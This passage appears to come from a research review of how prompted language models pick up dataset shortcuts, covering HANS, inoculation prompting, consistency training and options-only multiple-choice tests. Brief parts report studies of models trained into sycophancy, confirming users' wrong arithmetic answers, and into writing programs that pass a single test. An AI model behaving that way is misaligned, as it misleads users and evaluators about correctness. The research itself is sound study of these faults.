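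Sadrieh also found that a template is rarely best or worst for every item. On average, 54% of the variation on individual items came from how particular wordings interacted with particular items, rising above 70% on ANLI and WiC. Prompts with similar accuracy can therefore disagree on many items. Two prompts that each score 60% on yes-or-no questions could give different answers to as many as 80% of them. The T0 paper measured sensitivity to wording by the spread of accuracy across prompts, which would not detect this disagreement.

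## How shortcuts return when a model sees examples from one dataset

Zero-shot testing avoids a dataset's artifacts only while the model has seen no examples from that dataset. Users of prompted models often add a few solved examples to the prompt or fine-tune the model on their own data, and either step can bring the artifacts back. Experiments with no examples, a few examples, and a full training set give some idea of how much exposure this takes.

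### Zero-shot scores on HANS

The T0 paper does not report T0's accuracy on HANS, which would be the most useful place to start. Webson and Pavlick included HANS in their study of misleading instructions, but they ran that test on ALBERT fine-tuned on a few RTE examples, so it does not measure T0's use of word overlap.

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) gives zero-shot results for MT-NLG, a much larger base model. Microsoft and NVIDIA trained it to predict text, without any multitask prompted training. It has 530 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. For HANS, the researchers turned each item into a question with the answers "True" and "False", and tested the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 for comparison.

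| Model | No examples | One example | Few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.79 | 49.92 | 49.79 |
| MT-NLG | 51.61 | 60.01 | 73.16 |

Half of the HANS items are entailed, so guessing would score 50%, and without examples both models were close to that. A model that relied entirely on word overlap would also score 50%, because it would get every entailed item right and every other item wrong. So would a model that answered "True" to everything, whatever the sentences. HANS cannot tell these last two apart, because in every item the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Telling them apart requires pairs with little overlap, as this constructed table of accuracies shows:

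| Way of answering | Full overlap, entailed | Full overlap, not entailed | Low overlap, entailed | Low overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "True" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| "True" if the words overlap | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| By meaning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

HANS provides figures for only the first two columns. Rajaee and colleagues' results on SNLI provide rough equivalents of the other two for BERT trained on MNLI. BERT wrongly answered "entailment" for most non-entailed pairs with full overlap but rarely for those with little overlap. A general preference for "entailment" would have produced similar error rates in both groups, so BERT was using the shortcut.

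The evidence for MT-NLG is less clear. Without examples, it scored 36.60% on the second round of ANLI, where guessing among three answers would give 33%. It could evidently do little NLI in this format, although it scored 78.20% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about a passage. Smith and colleagues attribute its zero-shot score on HANS to a strong preference for one of the two answers, which they think came from the pretraining text. They also write that such preferences made the model "very susceptible" to the overlap rules. On HANS alone, a preference for "True" produces the same answers as a rule that overlap means entailment.

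### Correcting for a preferred answer

A model's strong preference for one answer can hide its ability to distinguish entailed items from others. Suppose half the items in a test are entailed, and a model gives "True" a probability of 0.80 on those and 0.65 on the rest. If it answers "True" whenever the probability is above 0.5, it answers "True" every time and scores 50%. Raising the cut-off to 0.72 would give it a perfect score, because only the entailed items have probabilities above that.

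Smith and colleagues raised MT-NLG's accuracy on HANS to 78.6% by making a correction of this kind and adding more examples to the prompt. After the correction, the model consistently applied many of the grammatical rules that HANS tests, and most of the sentence patterns it still got wrong also confuse people.

This is good evidence that the model can use grammar to judge entailment, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use the shortcut. Every HANS item has full overlap, so if overlap raises the probability of "True" by a fixed amount, moving the cut-off cancels that effect along with any general preference for one answer. The model could still answer "True" too often for overlapping pairs in a dataset where only some pairs overlap. The correction may also depend on knowing roughly what share of the items are entailed, which someone with a new task usually doesn't know.

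### Examples in the prompt

MT-NLG improved quickly on HANS when its prompt included solved examples, and most versions of the model did best with two. Smith and colleagues found that two examples raised the combined probability of "True" and "False" from an average of 70% to 100% and weakened the model's preference for one answer. If they scored HANS as they did ANLI, by taking the more probable of the permitted answers, the higher combined probability would not change any prediction by itself, so the weaker preference is the more likely reason for the improvement.

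The labels of the examples affected accuracy, which was 70.2% with two examples and rose to 73% when both were entailed pairs. Entailed examples make the model answer "entailment" more often, so the gain suggests that it had been answering "non-entailment" too often, which is the opposite of the error the overlap shortcut produces. Both examples also agreed with the overlap rule, since every HANS premise contains all the words of its hypothesis. The model seems to have used them to adjust how often it gave each answer, without adopting the rule.

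Smith and colleagues also varied how closely the examples matched the test item. In most of their tests, no example shared the test item's sentence pattern, of which HANS has 30. Under this restriction, adding examples beyond the first few usually lowered accuracy. When they dropped the restriction, accuracy rose substantially as they added examples. With 30 equally common patterns, the chance that at least one of n random examples matches the test item is

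1 − (29/30)ⁿ

which is about 7% for two examples and 64% for thirty.

The researchers conclude that a model learns best from examples that resemble the test items, just as it does in fine-tuning. In HANS, all 1,000 items with the same sentence pattern have the same label, so a model can find the example whose grammar matches and copy its answer. This makes the effect look stronger. Some of the gain from unrestricted examples may therefore come from a new shortcut, learned from the prompt, that links a sentence pattern to a label.

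Brown and colleagues had hoped that a model learning from its prompt would avoid the spurious correlations that come with training on a narrow dataset. Smith and colleagues regard their results as first evidence that such a model does not avoid them automatically. Size and training helped somewhat. GPT-2 never did much better than guessing, however many examples it had, while the version of MT-NLG with the most pretraining, 270 billion tokens, could benefit even from examples that did not match the test item.

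These examples came from HANS itself, where the overlap rule is wrong half the time. Examples from an ordinary dataset would contradict the rule much less often. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested this less favourable case in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* by planting shortcuts in the examples. They found that models tended to follow these shortcuts, and larger models were more likely to do so.

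This fits the MT-NLG results better than it may seem to. A larger model is better at finding patterns in its prompt, which helps when the pattern is the task and hurts when it is an accident of the examples. Accidental patterns are common in short prompts. Suppose a prompt has four examples, two for each answer, and a given word has a one-half chance of appearing in each example. The chance that the word lines up perfectly with the answers, in one direction or the other, is 2/2⁴, or 1/8. Among 20 such independent words, the chance that at least one lines up is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%. With 16 examples, that chance falls below 0.1%. A real artifact of the dataset, by contrast, lines up with the answers however many examples the prompt contains.

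### Fine-tuning on small samples

In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) compared prompted models before and after fine-tuning on small samples. The models relied on word overlap much more after fine-tuning than in zero-shot tests. Utama and colleagues infer that fine-tuning can destroy useful knowledge from pretraining. Adding a penalty for moving the model's weights away from their pretrained values improved results on three challenge sets.

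The zero-shot half of that comparison has the same difficulty as MT-NLG's score, because a model that can barely do the task shows little sign of any shortcut. Before fine-tuning, for example, BERT scores near chance on both halves of HANS. Fine-tuning teaches the task and the shortcut together, so a fair comparison needs scores from both halves of the challenge set. If the penalty preserves real knowledge, the model should improve on the non-entailed items and keep most of its accuracy on the entailed ones. If it merely slows learning, both scores should move back towards 50%.

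A small random sample of MNLI training examples usually contains no direct evidence for or against the overlap rule. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, about 82% of 32-example samples would include neither a supporting example nor a counterexample, while about 16% would include at least one supporting example and about 2% at least one counterexample. Where such a small sample still produces the shortcut, the model has probably learned from looser overlap, since entailed hypotheses often repeat many of the premise's words but not all. It may also already have associated similar sentences with each other before seeing the sample, and the first few labels then connected that similarity to "entailment".

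The prompt's wording may also influence how strongly a model picks up the shortcut. Webson and Pavlick trained ALBERT on a few RTE examples with different templates, then tested it on HANS without further training. Models trained with instructive and irrelevant templates performed similarly. Those trained with misleading templates did worse, most of all on non-entailed items where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in another order.

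The two misleading templates about shared words may be partly responsible, because training a model to answer them with NLI labels encourages it to count shared words. A simpler explanation is that these models had learned less. After 32 training examples, ALBERT's median accuracy on RTE was 65.2% with moderately misleading templates and 70.2% with instructive ones. Webson and Pavlick present the HANS results as preliminary and show them only as a graph, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

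The researchers had planned a finer test. Some of their instructive templates are about what strictly follows from the premise, and others are about what a reader may reasonably assume. HANS exaggerates the difference between these two kinds of inference, so it could have shown whether models respond differently to the two kinds of template. The researchers dropped the question when they found that models could not even tell sensible templates from absurd ones.

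### Restaurant reviews with a planted cue

Later experiments on shortcuts and fine-tuning start from instruction-tuned models. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the topics it mentions, such as food, service or ambiance. For training, they kept only reviews that mentioned ambiance and had a rating of 3 or 4, and reviews that did not mention it and had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. In the test reviews, this relation was reversed.

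The training data contain no counterexamples. The cue narrows the rating to two or three possibilities, and the model has to read the review to choose among them. If the reversal were complete, a model that does this would get every test review wrong, because it would always choose from the wrong end of the scale.

Ordinary fine-tuning on these data led to considerably lower accuracy on the reversed test than fine-tuning on data without the pattern. So earlier instruction tuning did not stop Llama from learning the shortcut, just as it did not stop OLMo-2 from learning the synthetic sentence patterns. Neither experiment tests the dilution claim.

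Wichers and colleagues then added a sentence describing the shortcut to every training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They left it out at test time. They call this *inoculation prompting*. Training with the best of six such sentences recovered most of the accuracy lost in ordinary fine-tuning, and the resulting model also did much better than Llama did before any fine-tuning on reviews. The results are averages over at least ten training runs.

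Several comparisons help explain why this works. Sentences that made the same claim about food or shoe size helped much less, so including an unusual sentence in the training prompts and omitting it from the test prompts was not enough. Telling the model only at test time that reviews can have any rating regardless of category made little difference. Describing the pattern worked better than telling the model to follow it. The method still beat all the alternatives in a second experiment with food as the cue, where the pattern was harder to notice because the prompts did not list the topics.

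The comparison with shoe size matters for prompted mixtures because, if a dataset's templates have distinctive wording, a model might use the dataset's shortcut only when it sees that wording and behave better elsewhere. The weak result for irrelevant sentences suggests that distinctive wording alone does not confine a shortcut very well. An ordinary template for Quora questions may identify the dataset without describing its artifact.

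### Why describing the shortcut reduces learning

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account. Fine-tuning changes a model only as far as its behaviour differs from the training data. If an added sentence already makes the model follow the cue, training has little left to change. They write the change in a behaviour, measured later under an ordinary prompt, as

change = k × (level in the training data − level the added sentence already produces)

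where k is the share of the training effect that carries over from prompts with the sentence to prompts without it.

Suppose the training data always follow the cue, and the untrained model follows it 10% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time with the added sentence. If k is 1, ordinary fine-tuning raises cue-following under the ordinary prompt by 90 points, to 100%, while fine-tuning with the sentence raises it by 10 points, to 20%. A separate test with GPT-4.1 mini varied the style of the answers. Across 32 combinations, k was close to 1, though somewhat lower where training had a large effect.

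If this account is right, the sentences that most strongly produce a behaviour before training should best prevent the model from learning it. The correlation between these two effects was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other settings (flattery, rude replies and programs written to pass a single test).

It also predicts that a training prompt can block useful learning. In the test of answer styles, asking for playful answers during training stopped the model from learning playfulness, but also empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic as well. Word overlap might cause the same problem in NLI, which Wichers and colleagues did not test. A prompt that made a model follow the overlap rule would also give it the right answer on most of the MNLI pairs to which the rule applies, leaving it little to learn from them.

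Inoculation does not erase the shortcut. When the researchers told the inoculated model at test time that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher ratings, its accuracy was lower than that of a model trained without the sentence, so it was relying on the cue more heavily. The model had learned to use the cue when told about it, which resembles the mixed strategy in the four-dataset example, except that here the researchers chose the signal that switches the shortcut on. Someone must also know the shortcut beforehand, which removes the main attraction of training on many tasks.

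### Training a model to agree with itself

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether swarm distillation spreads shortcuts between prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven related methods on models with planted faults, including the ambiance cue in restaurant reviews.

The researchers first fine-tuned a model on 2,019 reviews in which ambiance goes with a positive rating. They then had the model label more reviews, using one of the methods to choose or revise its answers, and fine-tuned it on those labels. Two of the methods skip the labelling and train the model directly to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. The researchers then measured how often the model followed the cue on 4,279 reviews that contradict the pattern. The table gives results for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, including a baseline in which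 the model trains on its own most likely answers without any selection.

| Method | Runs in which cue-following fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer the model is most confident in | 28% | +2.2 |
| Choose among answers generated in different ways | 61% | −3.9 |
| Keep an answer only if another format gives the same one | 36% | +2.5 |
| Revise a first draft | 48% | +0.1 |
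| Score its own answer | 60% | −2.7 |
| Baseline without selection | 40% | +1.2 |
| Match internal activations with and without the cue | 30% | +9.5 |
| Match outputs with and without the cue | 70% | −13.2 |

Across all seven methods and all model sizes, cue-following fell in about half of 173 runs and rose or stayed the same in the rest. Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training has no systematic effect on this shortcut. However, the same methods made models trained to confirm a user's answers to arithmetic problems more likely to confirm wrong ones, and only a quarter of 174 runs reduced this tendency.

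The method closest to swarm distillation keeps an answer only when a second format gives the same answer. It raised cue-following by an average of 2.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. This slightly eases the concern that requiring agreement between formats could spread a shortcut, but it gives no reason to expect that doing so would remove one.

The last two rows of the table need more caution, because they show large changes in opposite directions that cancel out in the overall count. With only 20 runs each, neither result is statistically significant. The fall of 13.2 points may also have a trivial cause, since a badly damaged model might stop following the cue because it had stopped rating reviews sensibly. Across all the planted faults, models trained by matching outputs averaged 25.7% on MMLU, about what guessing would score on its four-option questions, while models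 trained on their own labels averaged about 52%. This explanation is only a suspicion, because the paper's MMLU averages are inconsistent across tables.

Africa and Mani expected consistency training to strengthen behaviour that stays the same when the prompt changes, and to weaken behaviour that does not. Cue-following did not increase, although one would expect it to be stable, since a review mentions ambiance however the prompt asks for the rating. One possible reason is that the models already followed the cue nearly as often as they could. Another is that the extra reviews seem to have come from the same filtered collection as the first training set. The cue and the true rating would then agree on all of them, so a model's own labels would look much the same whether it had used the cue or understood the review.

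They also examined whether selection could cause such changes. Suppose a method generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. They prove that selection strengthens the fault when η(s) rises with s and weakens it when η(s) falls. In most cases they measured, η(s) was nearly flat, so selection should have changed little. They attribute most of the effects they found to the shift in training data when a model trains on its own text. For the ambiance cue, the baseline without selection also changed little, so neither mechanism had much effect.

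Training reduced cue-following more often in ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models than in the runs with smaller models. Africa and Mani treat these results as exploratory because they trained each large model with only one random seed.

### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

The central question about multitask prompted training is whether it makes a model rely less on shortcuts than its base model does. Africa and Mani come closest to a direct comparison, with 25 runs each for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. After consistency training, cue-following fell by 0.3 points in the base model and rose by 1.8 points in the tuned one. Because both models had already learned the shortcut before consistency training, these figures do not show whether instruction tuning made it harder to learn.

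None of the other experiments fills this gap. Smith and colleagues tested a base model but no instruction-tuned version of it, Webson and Pavlick tested ALBERT on HANS but did not compare T0 with T5+LM there, and Wichers and colleagues used only the tuned version of Llama 3 for the restaurant reviews.

Researchers could run this comparison without much difficulty by giving a base model and its tuned version the same HANS items, together with pairs that share few words, and recording how often each model answers "entailment" in each group. They could then fine-tune both models on the same sample of MNLI and repeat the test. A difference before fine-tuning would be evidence about what the models had learned from earlier data, while a difference that appeared only afterwards would show whether instruction tuning makes a model more or less likely to pick up a new shortcut. The tuned model must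 never have trained on NLI, which rules out most current ones because collections such as Flan include NLI datasets. T0 and T5+LM still meet that condition.

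## Why a good score on an unseen dataset may still rest on a shortcut

A model that was never trained on a dataset may still use a shortcut there that it learned from other training data or from its pretraining text. If the shortcut also predicts the new dataset's labels, using it raises the score. A good score is therefore evidence against a shortcut only if that shortcut would give wrong answers on the new dataset.

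### Question-answering datasets that share shortcuts

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared scores on unseen datasets with direct measurements of models' reliance on shortcuts. They studied extractive question answering, in which a model answers by copying words from a passage. The usual training dataset is SQuAD, for which crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. Researchers often judge the robustness of a SQuAD-trained model by its score on another question-answering dataset.

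The study measured five shortcuts known from earlier work. For each one, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut can solve and those it cannot, then computed the relative drop in accuracy:

reliance = (accuracy where it works − accuracy where it fails) / accuracy where it works

A model with 90% accuracy where the shortcut works and 81% where it fails has a reliance of 10%. The table gives conservative estimates for RoBERTa-large trained on SQuAD.

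| Shortcut | Rule | Reliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | The answer has a particular length | 12.08 |
| Question-word distance | The answer is close to words from the question | 5.11 |
| Entity match | The answer is the first entity of the type asked for, such as a person for "who" | 1.27 |
| Keyword match | The answer matches rare words in the question | 0.99 |
| Shared words | The answer contains words from the question | 0.21 |

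Answer length accounts for about three-fifths of the total drop. Some of that might occur without any shortcut, because answers must match the reference exactly and longer ones offer more chances for error.

Štefánik and colleagues then trained the same model on each of five other datasets and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts, again using SQuAD's validation questions. The last column of the next table comes from a separate comparison of ten SQuAD-trained models. It shows how well their ranking by score on each dataset agrees with their ranking by reliance on shortcuts.

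| Dataset | Average reliance after training on it (%) | Agreement of rankings when used as a test (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79 | 0.78 |
| NewsQA | 3.09 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD | 3.17 | 0.70 |
| Natural Questions | 3.22 | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | 15.28 | 0.87 |
| SearchQA | 16.21 | 0.25 |

Only the models trained on AdversarialQA or NewsQA relied on the shortcuts less than the SQuAD-trained model, and the differences were small. Training on Natural Questions made almost no difference, while training on TriviaQA or SearchQA raised reliance about fivefold. That increase may partly reflect the short names that answer trivia and quiz-show questions in TriviaQA and SearchQA. A model trained on such answers may do badly on SQuAD's longer ones for lack of practice.

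The figure of 3.17 for SQuAD is lower than the average of the five drops in the first table, 3.93. The researchers do not explain the difference. They examined seven shortcuts and kept the five that affected most models, so 3.17 may be the average over all seven.

Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is about 94% for TriviaQA and 55% for Natural Questions. The share for SQuAD's own validation set is 85%, so it was a better guide to which models were robust than two of the unseen datasets. For example, T5-large had the highest score on Natural Questions but relied on the shortcuts more than ELECTRA-large did (4.65% against 3.61%). With only ten models, the differences among the four highest values of τ are too small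 to mean much.

A constructed example shows how an unseen dataset can favour the less robust model. Suppose model A relies on a shortcut and gets 95% of questions right where it works and 40% where it fails, while model B gets 80% right in both cases. If the shortcut works on a share s of the new questions, model A's percentage score is

95s + 40(1 − s)

Model A scores above 80% whenever the shortcut works more than about 73% of the time. On a dataset where it works 90% of the time, model A would score 89.5% and appear to generalise better than model B.

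Štefánik and colleagues found that the same shortcuts can work on datasets from different sources, and mixing such datasets would not make those shortcuts less useful. They trained each model on a single dataset, so they did not test the effect of a mixture directly. Prompted mixtures contain many datasets that draw on Wikipedia, use crowd workers with similar instructions or present questions as multiple choice. T0's mixture includes AdversarialQA, but training on AdversarialQA alone reduced reliance on shortcuts by only about an eighth, so including it gives little reason to expect T0 to avoid them.

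Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had three language models write hypotheses for part of SNLI and found that the new data also contained annotation artifacts.

### Multiple-choice answers without the question

A multiple-choice test shows the correct answer alongside wrong ones, so a model can exploit any consistent difference in how the two kinds were written. To measure this, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. The last column of the table gives the estimated share of items that the model solved, assuming it guessed the rest. This share is (s − g) / (1 − g), where s is the model's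 score and g is the score expected from guessing.

| Test | Score from options alone (%) | Guessing (%) | Estimated share solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39 | 25 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA | 34 | 10 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41 | 10 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83 | 50 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 87 | 25 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 93 | 25 | 91 |

Without the beginning of the text, Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher on HellaSwag than T0+ did on the whole items after training on that dataset. Qwen3-4B is newer and may have used cues that T0+ did not, but a model can evidently reach a score like T0+'s without reading the beginning.

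Chandak and colleagues also found that efforts to improve a test can add artifacts. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten with wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the estimated share of questions solved from the options alone rose from 19% to 34%. Other researchers had selected GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, to reduce this problem. Given only the options, prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model did better.

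Fine-tuning on the options exposes the model to the dataset's artifacts. Qwen3-4B scored 31 points above guessing on MMLU-Pro's options after fine-tuning, and 13 points above guessing (23%) without it. In this case, the model kept less than half of its advantage without that exposure, but still a substantial part.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) had earlier tested prompted models on the answer options alone. Four open models, including Llama 2 70B, were tested on three datasets, and 11 of the 12 combinations scored higher than always choosing the most frequent letter. The largest gain was 33 points, with Llama 2 70B scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag. The prompts contained 5 to 25 solved examples, from which a model could have learned some of the dataset's patterns.

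In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options, without the questions or any worked examples. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting a model reason before answering improved its options-only score in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test.

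A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may have used a shallow cue or inferred what the question was. If the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model may pick the can because it is the only drink, or it may infer that the question is about recycling and answer that. Researchers read 180 explanations that three models wrote for ARC items and found both kinds of reasoning. When a model guessed a question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% if it was wrong. Explanations that used shallow cues, such as choosing the "messiest" number, more often led to wrong answers.

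These explanations are imperfect evidence of how a model chose its answer. They passed several consistency checks, and another model could usually tell from an explanation which option the first had picked. But an explanation can agree with an answer without having caused it. The models may also have seen some of the questions during training, although no guessed question matched the original word for word.

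A model that can answer from the options alone may not do so when it also sees the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a challenge set of 820 questions from six commonsense datasets to detect overreliance on the options, and found none in the 12 models they tested with the full questions. The 2025 study had less reassuring results on SuperGPQA's harder, graduate-level questions, where GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command-R scored about as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately. Reasoning before answering widened the gap between the two scores, so the models then made more use of the question.

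### Entailment judged by whether the hypothesis is familiar

Some shortcuts come from pretraining, so leaving NLI out of the fine-tuning mixture cannot remove them. A model may answer "entailment" because the hypothesis is a familiar or true statement, regardless of the premise. McKenna, Li and colleagues call this *attestation bias* (*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, 2023). They tested two base models, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, and the instruction-tuned GPT-3.5. Zero-shot results were close to random, so they included four solved examples with explanations in each prompt.

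The researchers first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without giving a premise. This resembles the hypothesis-only test but does not train the model on NLI labels. They then replaced the relation in each premise with a random one. For the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail the hypothesis.

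All three models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had judged the hypothesis to be true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.0 for PaLM and 2.2 for GPT-3.5). A manual check found that 9.6% of the altered premises still entailed their hypotheses, so some of the answers counted as wrong were correct. These pairs could explain the difference only if they were much more common among the hypotheses the models had judged to be true.

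McKenna and colleagues found further evidence by changing the names in entailed pairs. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference stays valid with any other country and food. Yet when they replaced the names with common ones of the same type, the share of entailed pairs that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. With rare names, it fell to 66.5%.

The table shows how much this bias can affect a score by separating items where the hypothesis's familiarity suggests the correct label from items where it suggests the wrong one. Scores run from 0 for random answers to 100 for perfect ones. Levy/Holt is a dataset of short sentence pairs like those above, and RTE-1 is part of the RTE dataset on which BigScience tested T0.

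| Model | Levy/Holt, right label | Levy/Holt, wrong label | RTE-1, right label | RTE-1, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

On Levy/Holt, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did little better than chance when familiarity suggested the wrong answer. The effect was smaller on RTE-1 and almost absent there for PaLM, so a good RTE score need not depend on the shortcut. GPT-3.5 still showed the bias after instruction tuning, but these results do not establish whether tuning weakened or strengthened it, because McKenna and colleagues did not test its base model.

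They also found a bias based on word frequency. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, and specific statements often entail general ones, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore do fairly well by answering "entailment" whenever the premise uses the rarer expression. With the names masked and the premises randomised, the models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the premise used the rarer expression.

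*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) tries to use attestation bias. If a premise is true and entails a hypothesis, the hypothesis must also be true. The method therefore uses only true premises, which makes the hypothesis's truth a better guide to the label. It raised two models' overall scores on Levy/Holt and made the models less sensitive to the bias. A higher score obtained this way still depends partly on what the model knows about the hypothesis.

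A more recent paper, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), describes such errors mathematically. It treats inference as a choice between two candidates and estimates how strongly pretraining favours each one from how often it occurs with a given task in the pretraining text. The model takes a shortcut when it chooses the more frequent candidate even though the prompt supports the other. This account can cover familiar hypotheses, but it does not by itself show how often current models make this mistake.

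### Practice on the test task and leaked test items

A model can also gain on an unseen dataset because its training included similar tasks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examined 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers were beginning to report adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing pretraining text by its effect on benchmark scores. They fitted the equation

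A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, r is the guessing score and c is the point at which models begin to beat it. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead after allowing for computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant on both tests. On GSM8K, the older models may have caught up because they learned mathematics as well as the format from the fine-tuning examples, so this result does not show that the newer models had learned only the format.

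The evidence for MMLU is stronger because the researchers also changed the format alone. When they scored each option on ARC and HellaSwag by its probability as a continuation, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When they listed the same options with letters, as in MMLU, the newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when its options were scored as continuations. Knowing more of the answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably better mainly at lettered multiple-choice questions. Leaked questions are a less likely explanation, unless the models had memorised them in a form that helped only with lettered options.

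T0's base model scored near chance on most of the held-out tasks, as many of the older models did before fine-tuning. Some of T0's lead over its base model may likewise come from practice with short answers and fixed choices. A model can be well practised in a format and still do the task properly, so this practice is not a shortcut, but it makes a higher score a poor measure of new ability.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the same idea to mathematical reasoning. They found that fine-tuning one model on different datasets changed its accuracy on the MATH500 test by more than 16 points, so the result depends on the data chosen. They instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for particular answers. The model first trains on one problem with a known answer, then on the test questions without their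 answers, where it is rewarded for whichever answer it gives most often.

Before this step, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the lead nearly vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage. The 27-point gap uses scores from the original papers, whose testing methods may have differed. To check whether the models were just fitting the test questions, Wang and Heckel also trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost equal, but this check would not detect a shortcut that works on both.

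Leaked test items are harder to measure. T0's developers searched C4 for copied text, but most developers do not publish the data needed for such a search. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues tested for memorised answers by giving models each question with four identical options, four blank options or no options. Only a model that had memorised the letter of the correct answer could succeed, and the models barely exceeded the baseline in one case. A model that had memorised the answer's wording but not its letter would fail this test and still benefit from the leak in ordinary use.

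Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite two studies in which models often did better on datasets that were already public when the models were trained. Leakage could explain this, but older datasets may also resemble other training data more closely. Neither this evidence nor the memorisation test shows how many points leaked items add to a score.

### Checks that separate these explanations

Each explanation predicts a different response to a change in the test:

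| Possible reason for a good score | Change to the test | Expected result if it is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| An artifact shared with the training data | Separate items where the shortcut works from equally hard items where it fails | Accuracy is much lower where it fails |
| Cues in the options | Keep the question but rewrite the options to remove the cue | Accuracy falls |
| A familiar hypothesis | Replace the premise with an unrelated one | The model still answers "entailment" |
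| Practice with the task or format | Give all the models the same fine-tuning first | The lead over other models shrinks |
| Leaked test items | Write new items of the same kind and difficulty | Accuracy falls on the new items |

Replacing a single option can remove a shortcut. One ARC question is about what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine without seeing the question, because it associated the other options (a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle) with a kitchen. When the 2025 study replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026) looks for such items automatically. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 answer from the options alone and guess the question, and another model then judges whether the guess matches the original. A correct answer with a wrong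 guess suggests a cue in the options.

Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the options and have the model write its own answer, which a second model compares with the reference answer. On hard problems from the MATH dataset, this grading agreed almost perfectly with a program that checks mathematical answers (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Multiple-choice marking reached only 0.26, mostly because models chose the right option for problems they could not solve without the options. Shortcuts may not explain all of those cases, since there are also legitimate ways to use the options, such as substituting each one into an equation.

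The fine-tuning check can interfere with the others. The 100,000 questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for MMLU come from other multiple-choice datasets, so training on them gives every model practice with the format and whatever artifacts the answer options contain. Two models might then reach the same score through the same shortcut. To avoid hiding a difference between them, researchers should measure accuracy before and after fine-tuning on items where the shortcut fails.
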